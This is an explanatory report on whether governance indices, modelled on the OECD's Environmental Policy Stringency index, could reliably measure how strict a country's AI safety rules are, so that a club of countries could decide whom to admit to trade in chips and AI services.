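# Whether governance indices can measure how strict a country's AI safety rules are

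## What a club of countries would need to know about a foreign AI regime

An AI safety regime is the set of laws, institutions and enforcement by which a country requires developers of advanced AI to control serious risks. A regime's stringency is how much it demands of developers and how strongly it deters violations. Researchers often compare national policies with a composite index, a single score computed by scaling, weighting and combining several indicators. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, scores the stringency of environmental policy this way, and several groups now publish country scores for AI. Most of these scores are used to identify weaknesses or press governments to improve. Some proposals for governing advanced AI would use a score for the harder task of helping a club of countries judge how stringent a foreign regime is.

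Suppose a club of countries agrees to trade AI services, chips and computing power freely with one another, and to withhold them from countries with lax safety rules. A country with an AI statute and a new agency applies to join, and its minister insists that its rules are as strict as anyone's. The club has to decide whether that is true, then defend its decision to an applicant with a lot of money at stake. Could it rely on a published country score to decide?

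### From climate clubs to AI clubs

The club's purpose is to stop regulatory arbitrage, in which a company avoids strict rules by moving development or sales to a country with weaker ones. A developer facing a long safety review at home could train its model abroad and sell access over the internet, so its home country would still face the risk. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) point out in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that many models are available online from anywhere, and that competition can push firms and states to take greater risks.

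In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus proposed a remedy for a similar problem. Voluntary climate treaties attract free riders because every country benefits when others cut their carbon emissions, whether or not it cuts its own. In Nordhaus's climate club, members commit to a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on imports from non-members, which makes staying out more expensive than joining. The entry condition is easy to compare across countries because it is a price per tonne of carbon dioxide, although exemptions and subsidies complicate the comparison. AI safety rules have no common unit that would allow such a simple comparison.

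Trager and colleagues offer the clearest proposal for such a club for AI. Their International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions rather than firms, checking whether a country had written the agreed standards into law and could enforce them reliably. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to export specialized chips to those jurisdictions. In a stronger variant, a state would have to put these trade bans into its own law to be certified. Punishing outsiders would then be the default, and members would have to organize to avoid it. This variant would be fragile, however, because if one key market left, others might follow. In a shorter piece, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major players could start the scheme and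 let trade policy draw in the rest.

Trager and colleagues sketch three kinds of licence that a certifier could look for. The first covers models whose training takes more than about 10^24 floating point operations (arithmetic calculations), the second covers firms that train models above a certain amount of computing, and the third covers data centres with more than about 1,000 high-end chips. An assessor can check for such licences far more easily than for a "commitment to responsible AI". But as algorithms improve, developers can train equally dangerous models with less computing. Some of those models then fall below a fixed threshold, so a regime can become laxer in that respect even if its text stays the same.

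A club would also have to decide who checks each country's regime. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes several options. In the least intrusive, states report on their own compliance, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. More intrusive bodies examine a country's rules and sometimes whether its regulators enforce them. Self-reporting is easy, but Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, compared it to a sign saying that the owner of a house has inspected the elevator, which inspires less confidence than an independent inspection. Full inspection of frontier AI firms, however, could let inspectors carry away technical secrets, so Trager and colleagues leave oversight of the most advanced firms to their home governments. The certifier they propose would often judge a regulator from outside, without seeing everything that the regulator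 sees.

### How strict is strict?

A club also has to decide what to require of developers. One demanding option is affirmative safety, which requires developers to show that a system is safe enough before they proceed. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators name categories of risk, set a ceiling for each, and require developers to provide evidence that they stay below it. The evidence could come from a model's behaviour, internal workings or training, and from the company's security and emergency planning.

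The model here is nuclear power, where US reactor designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. Wasil and colleagues give purely illustrative ceilings for AI, such as 1 in 100,000 for a major global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock from automation.

If countries A and B both put the burden of proof on developers, an assessor who records "developers must demonstrate safety: yes" gives them the same mark, even if A limits the risk from biological weapons to 1 in 1,000 and B limits it to 1 in 100,000. Even these limits can't be compared without knowing whether they apply per model or per year, and what evidence each regulator accepts. If A sends back weak safety cases and B approves them, A may well be the stricter of the two despite its higher limit.

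### Whether anyone has proposed or built such a gate

No government appears to have adopted a club of this kind in 2025 or 2026. The closest official proposal is a U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March. It would halt construction of AI data centres until Congress passes certain safeguards. It would also bar exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training and running AI at scale, to any country without "comparable" statutes or regulations in effect. A House version has been in committee since June, according to LegiScan's entry for the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) that the sponsors want to stop a global race.

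The bill does not define "comparable" and leaves the measurement problem entirely to the Secretary of Commerce. The benchmark is a set of American laws that Congress has yet to pass, covering not only government review of AI products before release but also job losses, electricity bills, climate effects, local consent and union labour. A country with severe safety reviews might fail because it has no apprenticeship rules. Since the text requires only that the laws be in effect, a country with statutes identical to the American ones might pass even if it had no inspectors. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) also uses American law as the benchmark. It proposes a treaty whose signatories would restrict outsiders' access to high-end chips and impose hardware requirements "at least as strong" as those in the US, which again assumes that somebody can measure strength.

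Researchers continue to propose making access to chips depend on safety rules. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes denying advanced chips to any state without a frontier AI regime certified by an international agency. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues for placing safety conditions on chip exports. It cites a US rule that the government withdrew in May 2025 as a sign that officials were willing to tie market access to verifiable compliance.

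Politicians have mostly called for something looser. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission urged mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. That month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence and prevent its development abroad, partly through export controls. Their announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), gave no test for judging other countries' rules.

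Existing groupings select members on other grounds. Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on chip, AI and mineral supply chains, had 24 signatories by August 2026, and 29 countries had signed the agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). A draft US letter warned 35 countries that they could not join both camps (Stanciuc, 2026, *Pax Silica*). That condition tests alignment with Washington. Other groups form around shared values. The founders of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, for example, tied it to human rights and democracy (*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, 2026).

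The founding members' own rules would also be an embarrassment for a safety club. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that creates a voluntary scheme under which developers give the federal government up to 30 days of access to a model before release, and that expressly disclaims mandatory licensing. Tanner and colleagues note that the EU deferred its AI Act's obligations on high-risk systems by 16 months. If the club required the licensing regime that Trager and colleagues sketch, the United States would fail to qualify at the federal level, and a chip club without the United States would have little to withhold from non-members.

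### Four things that a country score can mix up

Capacity is a country's ability to build or use AI, which depends on chips, data centres and skilled people. The United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to figures from a UN scientific panel cited by Tanner and colleagues. That makes its rules important, but not necessarily strict.

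Readiness is a government's ability to make and carry out AI policy. A ready government has a strategy, a budget and officials who understand the subject, but it may still choose lenient rules. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) observe in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that Japan's 2025 AI statute works through guidance, information requests and public disclosure, and carries no penalties for private firms. Singapore has a detailed strategy, public money and a new framework for AI agents, along with non-binding governance tools.

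Respect for rights concerns how AI affects the people it is used on, such as a job applicant rejected by biased software or a claimant who wants to contest an automated decision. These protections matter, but a country could guarantee all of them and still place no duty on a company whose model can help design a pathogen.

The club needs to know how strict a country's safety duties on developers are. The other qualities bear on this only indirectly. Enforcement takes capable officials, for example, so readiness is useful evidence of whether a duty has any effect in practice. But readiness can't substitute for a duty that doesn't exist, and in an index that adds all the qualities together, a high readiness score can offset a missing duty.

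Researchers can keep these things apart. Prabhakar and colleagues compare the policies of eight jurisdictions and leave computing power, the size of the economy and the workforce out of the policy score. They say their framework evaluates policy on paper and doesn't estimate how well enforcement works. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) goes further. It grades rules for AI agents from S down to D, and the top two grades require regulatory action as well as rules. But its B grade requires only that agent-specific policy arrangements exist, however undemanding.

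Outside scorers may not be able to see every part of a regime. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves out defence and national security because governments often don't publish the relevant instruments, and a researcher can't tell whether a rule is unpublished or doesn't exist.

### Validity, reliability and gaming

Construct validity is how well a score measures the concept its makers say it measures. A written driving exam is a decent measure of whether someone knows the road signs, but it has poor construct validity as a measure of how safely that person drives.

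Psychologists and statisticians look for several kinds of evidence that a test measures what it is meant to measure. For a driving exam, content validity means the questions cover the whole subject, including motorways. Criterion validity means marks correspond to outcomes, so that people with high marks have fewer crashes. Convergent validity means marks agree with other good measures of the same skill, such as an instructor's rating. Discriminant validity means marks do not simply track something else, such as reading ability. With country scores, the usual concern is that they track national wealth.

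Criterion validity is hard to establish for AI safety scores. Crashes are common enough to count, but the disasters that a strict AI regime should prevent are rare or have never happened, so nobody can check a score against them. An assessor has to rely on intermediate signs, such as whether a regulator has ever delayed a release.

Reliability is the degree to which independent assessors, or repeated assessments, give the same score. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kilos and, a minute later, 74 is unreliable. A scale that always adds five kilos is reliable but still wrong, so agreement among assessors is necessary but, by itself, little evidence that their scores are correct.

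Gaming means raising a score without a matching improvement in what it is meant to measure. A restaurant that scrubs its kitchen only on the morning of an announced inspection is gaming its hygiene rating. A government could game a governance index by passing an impressive statute and leaving the actual duties to regulations it never writes.

### The two errors of a gate

A club can wrongly admit a country with lax AI rules or wrongly exclude one with strict rules. Admitting a lax country lets companies avoid strict rules by operating there, with access to the club's chips and markets. Excluding a strict country reduces trade and also weakens the incentive to adopt strict rules, which the club depends on, because other governments see a country take on the political difficulty of strict rules and get nothing for it.

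Suppose 40 countries apply to join, 10 with strict enough regimes and 30 without, and the club's score classifies 90 percent of each group correctly. The club would admit 9 strict countries and 3 lax ones, so a quarter of its new members would fall short. A developer looking for weak rules needs only one lax member. If each lax applicant independently has a 10 percent chance of passing, the chance of rejecting all 30 is 0.9^30, or about 4 percent. To be 95 percent sure of admitting none, the club would need a score that passes no more than about one lax applicant in 585.

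The club could raise its pass mark (the score a country needs for admission), but it would then exclude more countries with strict rules. Errors are also more likely for countries near the pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 60 out of 100 and the score has a typical random error (a standard deviation) of 5 points. A country that deserves a 75 will almost never fail, but one that deserves a 62 will fail about one time in three. Applicants that want access with the least effort will aim for just above 60, where the score is least reliable for telling a strict regime from a lax one.

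Errors of this size are tolerable in an index used for diagnosis or advocacy. If it ranks a country 14th when 19th would be fairer, the government complains, the researchers fix it in the next edition, and readers can look at the component scores in the meantime. The same errors matter more when a club uses the index to decide which countries get access, because one point can separate full access from none.

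A score fit to decide entry would have to pass five tests:

1. It measures the right concept, which is the stringency of safety duties on developers.
2. Independent assessors who look at the same regime score it consistently.
3. It has a defensible pass mark, with a reason for drawing the line there and not five points higher or lower.
4. It has a link to practice, so that a high score reflects what regulators enforce and what firms do.
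5. It resists gaming by governments that know the formula and badly want to get in.

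## How the OECD scores the stringency of environmental policy

Economists have tried for decades to measure how strict environmental rules are, largely to find out whether strict rules reduce employment or drive factories abroad. One result is the OECD's Environmental Policy Stringency (EPS) index, which gives a country a score from 0 to 6 for each year. It is the closest existing model for the score an AI club would need, because its makers wanted to grade the rules themselves, not how clean, rich or well governed a country is.

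Botta and Koźluk (2014) built the index, and Kruse, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2022) revised it in a paper with the same main title, *Measuring environmental policy stringency in OECD countries*. The revised index covers 34 OECD members plus Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa, for every year from 1990 to 2020. No later version seems to exist, as the OECD's page on the index still listed 2022 as the latest update and 2020 as the last year of data in September 2026.

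The OECD defines stringency as the explicit or implicit price that a policy puts on polluting. A carbon tax sets an explicit price. A limit on a power station's sulphur emissions sets an implicit one, because the owner has to buy filters or cleaner coal to meet it. In principle, this allows countries that tax pollution and countries that restrict it to be compared on the same scale. Comparing energy taxes alone would miss the other policies that governments use.

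### What goes into the index

The index combines 13 policy instruments in three groups. The market-based group has six instruments that put a price on pollution: taxes on carbon dioxide, nitrogen oxides, sulphur oxides and diesel, the price of carbon permits, and the share of electricity that must come from renewable sources under tradable certificate schemes. The non-market group has four legal limits, one on the sulphur in diesel and three on emissions from large new coal-fired power plants. The technology-support group covers public spending on low-carbon energy research and the prices that governments guarantee for solar and wind power.

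Technology support fits the definition of stringency least well. A research grant imposes a cost on polluters only in the loose sense that they don't receive it. A government can therefore raise its score by increasing this support, without placing requirements on anyone.

### From a raw value to a score

The raw values are in different units, such as dollars per tonne and milligrams per cubic metre, so Kruse and colleagues convert them all to the 0–6 scale before adding them. For each instrument, they rank all the country-years in which the policy existed from laxest to strictest. A country without the policy scores 0, and a value stricter than the 90th percentile scores 6. They divide the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles into five equal steps to set the scores from 1 to 5.

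For renewable electricity quotas, for example, the 10th percentile is 2 percent of electricity and the 90th is 17 percent. The 15-point gap is divided into five steps of 3 points each. A quota of up to 5 percent scores 1, a quota between 5 and 8 percent scores 2, and so on. Any quota above 17 percent scores 6.

Four instruments have a few extreme values that would distort the scoring. The 90th percentile for taxes on nitrogen oxides is $4,755 a tonne and the 10th is $14, so equal steps would be nearly $950 wide and most countries would fall into the bottom one. For these instruments, Kruse and colleagues use the 25th and 75th percentiles instead. For nitrogen oxides these are $41 and $278, which reduces the steps to about $47. The drawback is that a tax of $280 and a tax of $4,700 both score 6.

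The thresholds are based on what governments have done, so a 6 means strict by the standards of these 40 countries between 1990 and 2020. If all of them had been lax, the least lax would still have scored 6. A club that wanted to know whether a country's rules were strict enough would have to set its own standard.

The final score is the simple average of the three group scores. Within each of the market-based and non-market groups, all instruments count equally. In the technology group, research spending gets half the weight, and solar and wind share the other half, so one step up in research spending raises the final score three times as much as one step up in the carbon tax. Kruse and colleagues acknowledge that weights vary with the number of instruments in a group, and publish the component scores so that others can weight them differently.

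### One country in one year

The country in this table is imaginary, but the bands are the real ones.

| Group | Instrument | Raw value | Band | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-market | Nitrogen oxides limit, new coal plant | 200 mg/m³ | 143–248 | 5 |
| Non-market | Sulphur oxides limit, new coal plant | 200 mg/m³ | 143–268 | 5 |
| Non-market | Particulates limit, new coal plant | 20 mg/m³ | 0–20 | 6 |
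| Non-market | Sulphur limit in diesel | 10 parts per million | 0–10 | 6 |
| Market-based | Carbon permit price | $25 per tonne | 20–30 | 3 |
| Market-based | Renewable electricity quota | None | No policy | 0 |
| Market-based | Carbon dioxide tax | $45 per tonne | 40–50 | 5 |
| Market-based | Nitrogen oxides tax | $150 per tonne | 137–184 | 3 |
| Market-based | Sulphur oxides tax | None | No policy | 0 |
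| Market-based | Diesel tax | 55% of pre-tax price | 50–60% | 5 |
| Technology support | Public low-carbon energy research | 0.03% of GDP | 0.027–0.040% | 3 |
| Technology support | Solar price support | 1.0 × global generating cost | 0.81–1.21 | 3 |
| Technology support | Wind price support | 1.0 × global generating cost | 0.95–1.27 | 2 |

The four non-market scores average 5.5 and the six market-based scores average 2.67. The solar and wind scores average 2.5, and averaging that with the research score of 3 gives 2.75 for technology support. The final score is (5.5 + 2.67 + 2.75) / 3, or 3.64. That would put the country somewhat above the 2020 OECD average of (5.07 + 1.87 + 2.32) / 3, or 3.09.

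Now suppose the government raises its carbon tax from $45 to $55. The tax moves up one band, and the final score rises to 3.69. Raising the tax further to $200 doesn't change the score, even though polluters would pay much more. If the government had instead kept the tax at $45 and increased research spending from 0.03 to 0.045 percent of GDP, its score would have risen to 3.81.

Countries that charge polluters the same amount can also get different scores. Suppose country A taxes all its carbon emissions at $60 a tonne, while country B taxes half of its emissions at that rate and requires permits costing $60 a tonne for the other half. A scores 6 for its tax and 0 for permits, while B scores 6 for both, so B's final score is a third of a point higher. Kruse and colleagues note that the market-based scores don't reflect exemptions or the share of a country's emissions that a tax or trading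 scheme covers. A $60 tax that exempted every steelworks and power station would get the same score as A's tax.

### Why pollution suits this method

Poland and South Korea can regulate the same pollutants from the same kinds of plant, and limits on nitrogen oxides can be compared in a common unit, the milligram. The index also covers 40 countries over 31 years, or 1,240 country-years, which is enough to show what a lax or a strict carbon tax looks like. AI safety duties have no such common unit, and few have existed for long.

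These conditions also make the score highly reliable. Two analysts who apply the published thresholds to the same raw values will get the same score, because neither has to judge whether a policy is "robust" or "comprehensive".

Collecting the raw values was harder. Kruse and colleagues searched international databases and national statistics, then wrote to ministries, which supplied up to 10 percent of the values. About 15 percent were still missing, roughly 2,400 of about 16,000, and the team filled these in using fixed rules. If a country's first recorded emission limit dated from 1998, they assumed it had no limit before then. If a carbon tax rate was missing for the latest years, they extended the earlier trend. These rules are reasonable for research, but a country that missed a pass mark because of an extrapolated tax rate would have grounds to complain.

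### Whether the score tracks anything real

Kruse and colleagues compare the index with several other measures. The figures below are correlations, which run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship.

| Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|
| World Economic Forum score for energy rules and environmental treaties, 2019 | 0.58 |
| Yale index of environmental performance, 2010 | 0.33 |
| Yale index of environmental performance, 2020 | 0.54 |
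| Carbon emissions per unit of GDP | −0.32 |
| People's exposure to fine particulate pollution | −0.12 |
| OECD measure of the burden that environmental rules place on business, 2018 | 0.22 |
| Carbon footprint of what a country consumes, 2017 | 0.34 |

The first result is decent convergent evidence, since the World Economic Forum was also trying to grade rules. But with a correlation of 0.58, the two measures can still rank individual countries quite differently. Germany comes first on the Forum's list but is only in the upper third of the EPS index, behind France, Switzerland and Luxembourg.

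The EPS index is only weakly linked to business burdens such as permit paperwork and rules that favour established firms over new ones, so it is apparently not just measuring red tape. Its link with actual pollution is also weak, which is less encouraging. The correlation with particulate exposure is close to zero (−0.12), and only −0.27 without China and India, which have middling scores and very dirty air.

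Countries with stricter policies have larger carbon footprints from consumption, the opposite of the expected result. Kruse and colleagues suggest that these countries may import goods whose polluting production has moved abroad, the same kind of leakage that an AI club would try to prevent. Wealth probably contributes too, because rich countries tend to regulate more and buy more.

Changes over time offer better evidence than comparisons of countries in a single year. In *Environmental policy stringency and CO2 emissions*, Frohm, D'Arcangelo and colleagues (2023) followed more than 50 economic sectors in 30 OECD countries. In the sector with median dependence on fossil fuels, a one-point rise in the EPS index was associated with carbon emissions that were 4 percent lower after two years and 12 percent lower after ten. In the 10 percent of sectors that rely most on fossil fuels, emissions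 were 11 and 19 percent lower. If the index measured only noise, it would be odd for the reductions to grow over time and to be largest in the sectors that rely most on fossil fuels.

That is good support for the index for a researcher studying the average effect of environmental policy. A club deciding whether to admit a country needs evidence that the score is accurate for that country. Errors that cancel out across 30 countries remain in a single country's score, so the index can predict average emissions quite well and still place the applicant a full point too high.

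### Four obstacles that more data won't remove

Brunel and Levinson (2016), in *Measuring the Stringency of Environmental Regulations*, argue that the main difficulties in measuring stringency are conceptual, though researchers often treat it as a problem of collecting data. The four difficulties they name are multidimensionality, simultaneity, industrial composition and capital vintage. The OECD's Environmental Policy Stringency (EPS) index has all four to some degree.

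Environmental policy is multidimensional because governments regulate many pollutants in many ways. If one country is stricter about air pollution and another about water pollution, which is stricter overall depends on how much weight each type of pollution gets. The EPS index sets the weights by averaging 13 selected instruments. Botta and Koźluk, who developed the index, call it a simplification of a multidimensional reality.

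Simultaneity means that rules affect pollution while pollution and the economy also affect the rules. China's score rose by 2.9 points between 2000 and 2020, more than any other country's except France's. China also has some of the worst particulate pollution of the countries in the index. The pollution probably helped persuade the government to adopt strict rules, rather than the rules causing the pollution, but a simple correlation doesn't show which caused which.

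Economic conditions can change a score even when the law stays the same. Permit prices may fall in a recession because factories produce and pollute less, which makes a trading scheme look laxer. The price of a European Union carbon permit dropped to zero in 2007 because too many had been issued for the scheme's pilot phase and companies couldn't carry them over to the next year. The diesel score records tax as a share of the pre-tax price, so an unchanged tax looks stricter when oil gets cheaper.

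Companies' spending on compliance is an imperfect measure of stringency because it also depends on a region's mix of industries. A region full of steelworks will spend more than a region full of banks under the same law. Levinson (2000), in *An Industry-Adjusted Index of State Environmental Compliance Costs*, corrected for this in US data from 1977 to 1994 and found that the mix of industries played a large role in how much each state's firms paid.

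The EPS index mostly avoids that problem because it scores rules and prices instead of compliance spending. But the choice of which policies to count can still let industry mix skew the scores. The three limits on new coal plants make up a quarter of the index. Switzerland, one of the four top scorers in 2020, has no coal-fired power stations, so strict limits there cost nobody anything. The index also leaves out farming emissions, which make up a relatively large share of the total in New Zealand and Brazil, so it could miss much of what those two governments do, or fail to do, about emissions.

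Capital vintage is the age of a country's factories and power stations. Environmental laws often set tougher standards for new plants than for old ones, which can encourage owners to keep the old ones running. How strict the laws are in practice therefore depends on how many old plants they exempt. The EPS index scores only the limits for new coal plants, so a government that makes every ageing power station install filters scores no higher than one that exempts them all.

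An earlier version of Brunel and Levinson's paper, *Measuring environmental regulatory stringency*, proposes a measure based on emissions data, with separate calculations possible for different pollutants. Its large advantage over scoring legal texts is that a country wouldn't get credit for a limit that everybody ignores, because such a limit doesn't reduce emissions. But emissions also depend on fuel prices, technology and geography, so researchers would still have to work out how much of a reduction the rules caused.

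Choosing between such measures is itself a problem. *Measuring environmental policy stringency* (Galeotti, Salini and Verdolini, 2020) calculates several indicators and tests statistically how far they convey the same information. It then uses them in two studies, one of environmental innovation and one of energy efficiency, to show the implications of choosing one indicator over another. A researcher can report results for several indicators, but a club has to pick one, and an applicant that fails will point to another on which it would have passed.

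### Missing subjects and missing inspectors

The index covers climate change and air pollution because those areas have the best data. It leaves out water, waste and biodiversity. Local governments often set the rules for water and waste, which makes a national score difficult, and some policies can't easily be expressed as a number. For example, Kruse and colleagues see no easy way to turn national water management plans into comparable figures, because the plans vary so much between countries. Many AI policies look similarly hard to quantify, unlike a carbon tax.

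The index also doesn't measure enforcement. None of its 13 instruments covers how often inspectors visit, how large the fines are or how many plants comply. Two countries that limit nitrogen oxides to 140 milligrams both score 6, even if only one of them ever checks. This is a serious gap because the index defines stringency as the price a policy puts on polluting, and a limit that no one enforces puts hardly any price on it.

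### What changed in 2022

The original index had two main groups of policies, non-market and market-based. It counted research subsidies as non-market and guaranteed prices for renewable electricity as market-based. Kruse and colleagues moved both into a new technology-support group, which they gave a third of the total weight, and recalculated every score back to 1990.

The OECD dropped energy-efficiency certificates from its index because so few countries use them that most would have scored 0. It also dropped deposit-refund schemes, such as those for bottles, because the data were of doubtful quality and recorded only whether a country had a scheme, which was too little information to measure stringency.

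The revision also changed how the index treats support for wind and solar power. Kruse and colleagues now divide the guaranteed price by the global cost of generating the electricity, so a government doesn't look laxer merely because solar panels have become cheaper. Where governments have replaced guaranteed prices with auctions, they use the average winning bid. But auctions make developers compete, so a government can get the same wind farm for less money and receive a lower score as a result. Kruse and colleagues accept that part of the decline in technology support after 2011 may reflect a shift to more efficient policies.

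It is unclear whether countries' ranks changed between the old and new versions of the index. Kruse and colleagues publish no comparison of ranks. They compare only the averages of the two versions, which follow each other closely even though the new average covers 34 countries and the old one 26. Individual countries' scores can change a lot without changing the average much.

The grouping affects how much progress the index shows for the same policies. Between 2010 and 2020 the OECD average rose by 11 percent, from 2.78 to 3.09. With only the market-based and non-market groups, it would have risen by about 20 percent, from 2.88 to 3.47.

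### A broader OECD framework

The OECD has since built a much larger database, the Climate Actions and Policies Measurement Framework. The 2022 edition covered 50 countries and the European Union, with 130 variables grouped into 56 policies. By November 2025, the database had grown to 272 variables and 87 policies in 97 countries, with data up to 2024, according to the OECD's *The Climate Action Monitor 2025* (2025). That report found that the number and stringency of policies increased by only 1 percent in 2024. The newest edition, *The Climate Action Monitor 2026* (2026), appeared in November 2026.

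The framework scores each policy variable from 0 to 10 with a method much like the EPS index's, using percentiles of the observed values as thresholds. The thresholds stay fixed for several years at a time, so a country's score doesn't fall just because others have tightened their rules. In 2022, average scores ranged from 1.3 for Peru to 6.3 for the United Kingdom. Missing data generally get a 0 and are labelled as missing, whereas the EPS team would estimate a value. This avoids guesswork but can make a country's policies look lax when its statistics are poor.

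The OECD cautions that the framework records policies as the law states them, with no information on whether governments carry them out. A high score also doesn't mean a policy mix works, since a country with a few well-chosen policies may cut emissions more than one with dozens of badly chosen ones. Some scores of zero are sensible, because a Nordic country has good reason not to subsidize solar panels, and a country whose electricity is already clean has little need for subsidies to clean it up. The working paper that introduced the framework, *The climate actions and policies measurement framework*, reports a positive relationship between stronger climate action and larger emission cuts, but adds that a full assessment of effectiveness needs more analysis.

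The framework's developers compared carbon emissions with average policy stringency scores in 48 countries from 2000 to 2021. A rise in the score about as large as the average increase between 2015 and 2020 was associated with about 12 percent lower emissions. Each additional policy was associated with about 7 percent lower emissions, but the link was no longer statistically significant when the developers included both measures in the same calculation. What the policies demanded therefore explained emissions better than how many there were. The developers also had to add a separate measure of the rule of law to allow for differences in enforcement, because nothing in their own database could do so.

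### Trade access

No government appears to have used the EPS index to decide who gets access to its market. Kruse and colleagues suggested that the European Union's planned carbon border charge would require information on differences in stringency between countries. But the charge as enacted depends on the emissions from making each imported product, with a deduction for any carbon price already paid abroad. Officials have to check those emissions and payments, but they do not need to grade the exporting country's environmental policy as a whole.

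## What existing AI indices count, and whether they agree

None of the main country indices for AI measures how strictly governments regulate AI developers on safety. The OECD was well placed to build such a measure, given its experience with the EPS index, but the AI index it published in February 2026 (OECD, 2026) tracks national AI capabilities and governments' progress in carrying out the OECD's recommendations. The recommendations cover research funding, the wider AI ecosystem, governance, skills and jobs, and international cooperation. The OECD describes the governance area as shaping an "enabling" policy environment, so a government could presumably do well on governance while demanding little of developers.

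Some other indices sound closer to what a club needs. *The State of the Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025) compares nine and sorts them into two groups, with three in both. One group ranks countries on how well they develop and adopt AI. The other covers governance, ethics and democratic values, so a club would probably start there.

The Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI) covers more countries than any other index in the governance group. A South African think tank released the index's second edition in July 2026. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* explains that it compares 135 countries on five dimensions linked to human rights: AI in public services, ethics and sustainability, inclusion and diversity, labour and skills, and trust and safety.

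*Global Index for AI Safety* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025), from research institutes in Beijing, comes closest to a safety score, at least by name. The index (GIAIS) rates how prepared 40 countries are for AI safety problems. It applies the framework of the broader AGILE Index, whose 2025 edition scores 40 countries on 43 indicators.

The *Government AI Readiness Index 2025*, from the consultancy Oxford Insights, has the widest coverage, ranking 195 governments. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) assess how far a government can "harness AI to benefit the public". They score policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, resilience, and the development and spread of AI in the economy. They also accept that some governments will use "soft law", such as voluntary codes, for goals that others pursue through legislation. That is fair in a readiness index, but the difference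 between soft law and legislation would matter a great deal to a club.

Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool compares how active countries' AI sectors are. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* rates how well national AI policies fit democratic values.

| Index | Subject | Countries | Size | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIRAI, second edition | Protection of human rights as AI spreads | 135 | 5 dimensions | One local expert per country, plus reviewers |
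| GIAIS | Readiness for AI safety problems | 40 | 12 dimensions | The makers' survey of public information, plus databases |
| Oxford Insights, 2025 | Government's ability to use AI for public benefit | 195 | 69 indicators | AI-specific and general economic measures |
| Vibrancy Tool | Activity in the AI sector | 36 | 42 indicators | Counts of papers, patents, investment and the like |
| AI and Democratic Values | Fit with democratic values | 80 | 12 questions | Policy experts' answers |

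### From evidence to a score

GIRAI depends heavily on local knowledge. The Global Center on AI Governance hired one expert in each country to collect evidence covering November 2023 to September 2025. An open call for researchers, coordinators and reviewers drew more than 1,000 applicants, according to the center's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026).

A local expert can find and read a decree in Thai or Kyrgyz that a researcher in London would miss. But if Norway's expert defines "oversight body" more broadly than Thailand's expert does, Norway could score higher even if the two countries have the same institutions, unless a reviewer notices the inconsistency. The EPS index avoids this problem by using numerical thresholds.

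*Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2024) describes how the index's first edition was scored. Each expert answered 98 questions on each of 19 subjects, from gender equality to public procurement, for a total of 1,862 questions per country. For every subject, the team scored the government's written frameworks, its actions, and the work of outside bodies such as universities, charities and companies. It then averaged each of these three scores across the subjects to get a score out of 100, adjusted the results, and combined them using fixed weights.

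The adjustment used World Bank and Freedom House ratings of conditions such as the rule of law, corruption and freedom of expression. If countries A and B pass identical AI acts but B has worse courts and a less free press, B gets the lower score. This makes sense in a human-rights index, because a right to challenge an algorithm's decision does little good if the courts are corrupt. For a club, it means that part of the score has nothing to do with AI, and an applicant can't raise that part by tightening its AI rules. The second edition has a component called "enabling conditions", so these wider conditions apparently still count.

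The Center for AI and Digital Policy uses the simplest method. Its experts answer 12 questions about each country, and Puerta Pereira reports that a yes earns one point, a partial yes half a point and a no zero. The arithmetic is easy to check, but a demanding rule and a weak one can both get a yes.

For GIAIS, Zeng and colleagues searched public information for safety institutions, laws and technical frameworks. They took the rest of their data from outside sources, including a United Nations agency's cybersecurity index, a computer science library, patent records and an OECD monitor of AI incidents. They used percentiles to convert some of the raw counts into scores, much as the OECD does with pollution taxes.

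GIAIS takes points from a country for having more recorded AI safety incidents, which can mislead because the count depends on how many incidents get reported. The monitor recorded 366 AI incidents of all kinds in 2022 and 3,902 in 2023, and much of that rise probably came from journalists' new interest in chatbots. A country with an active AI industry and an inquisitive press will therefore look less safe than one where nobody reports the failures.

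A country's rank can also change because of an index's methods or mistakes, even if its policies stay the same. Iida and colleagues published their 2025 results in December, found that some scores and ranks were wrong, and replaced them in January. A club that had rejected an applicant based on the December results would have had to reconsider its decision.

China rose from 23rd to 8th in the same index in one year. Iida and colleagues attribute this to a growing body of evidence about Chinese AI, and they think a complete picture would put the country higher still. They had also changed the index's central question and raised the number of indicators from about 40 to 69. It's hard to tell how much of the rise reflects anything the Chinese government did.

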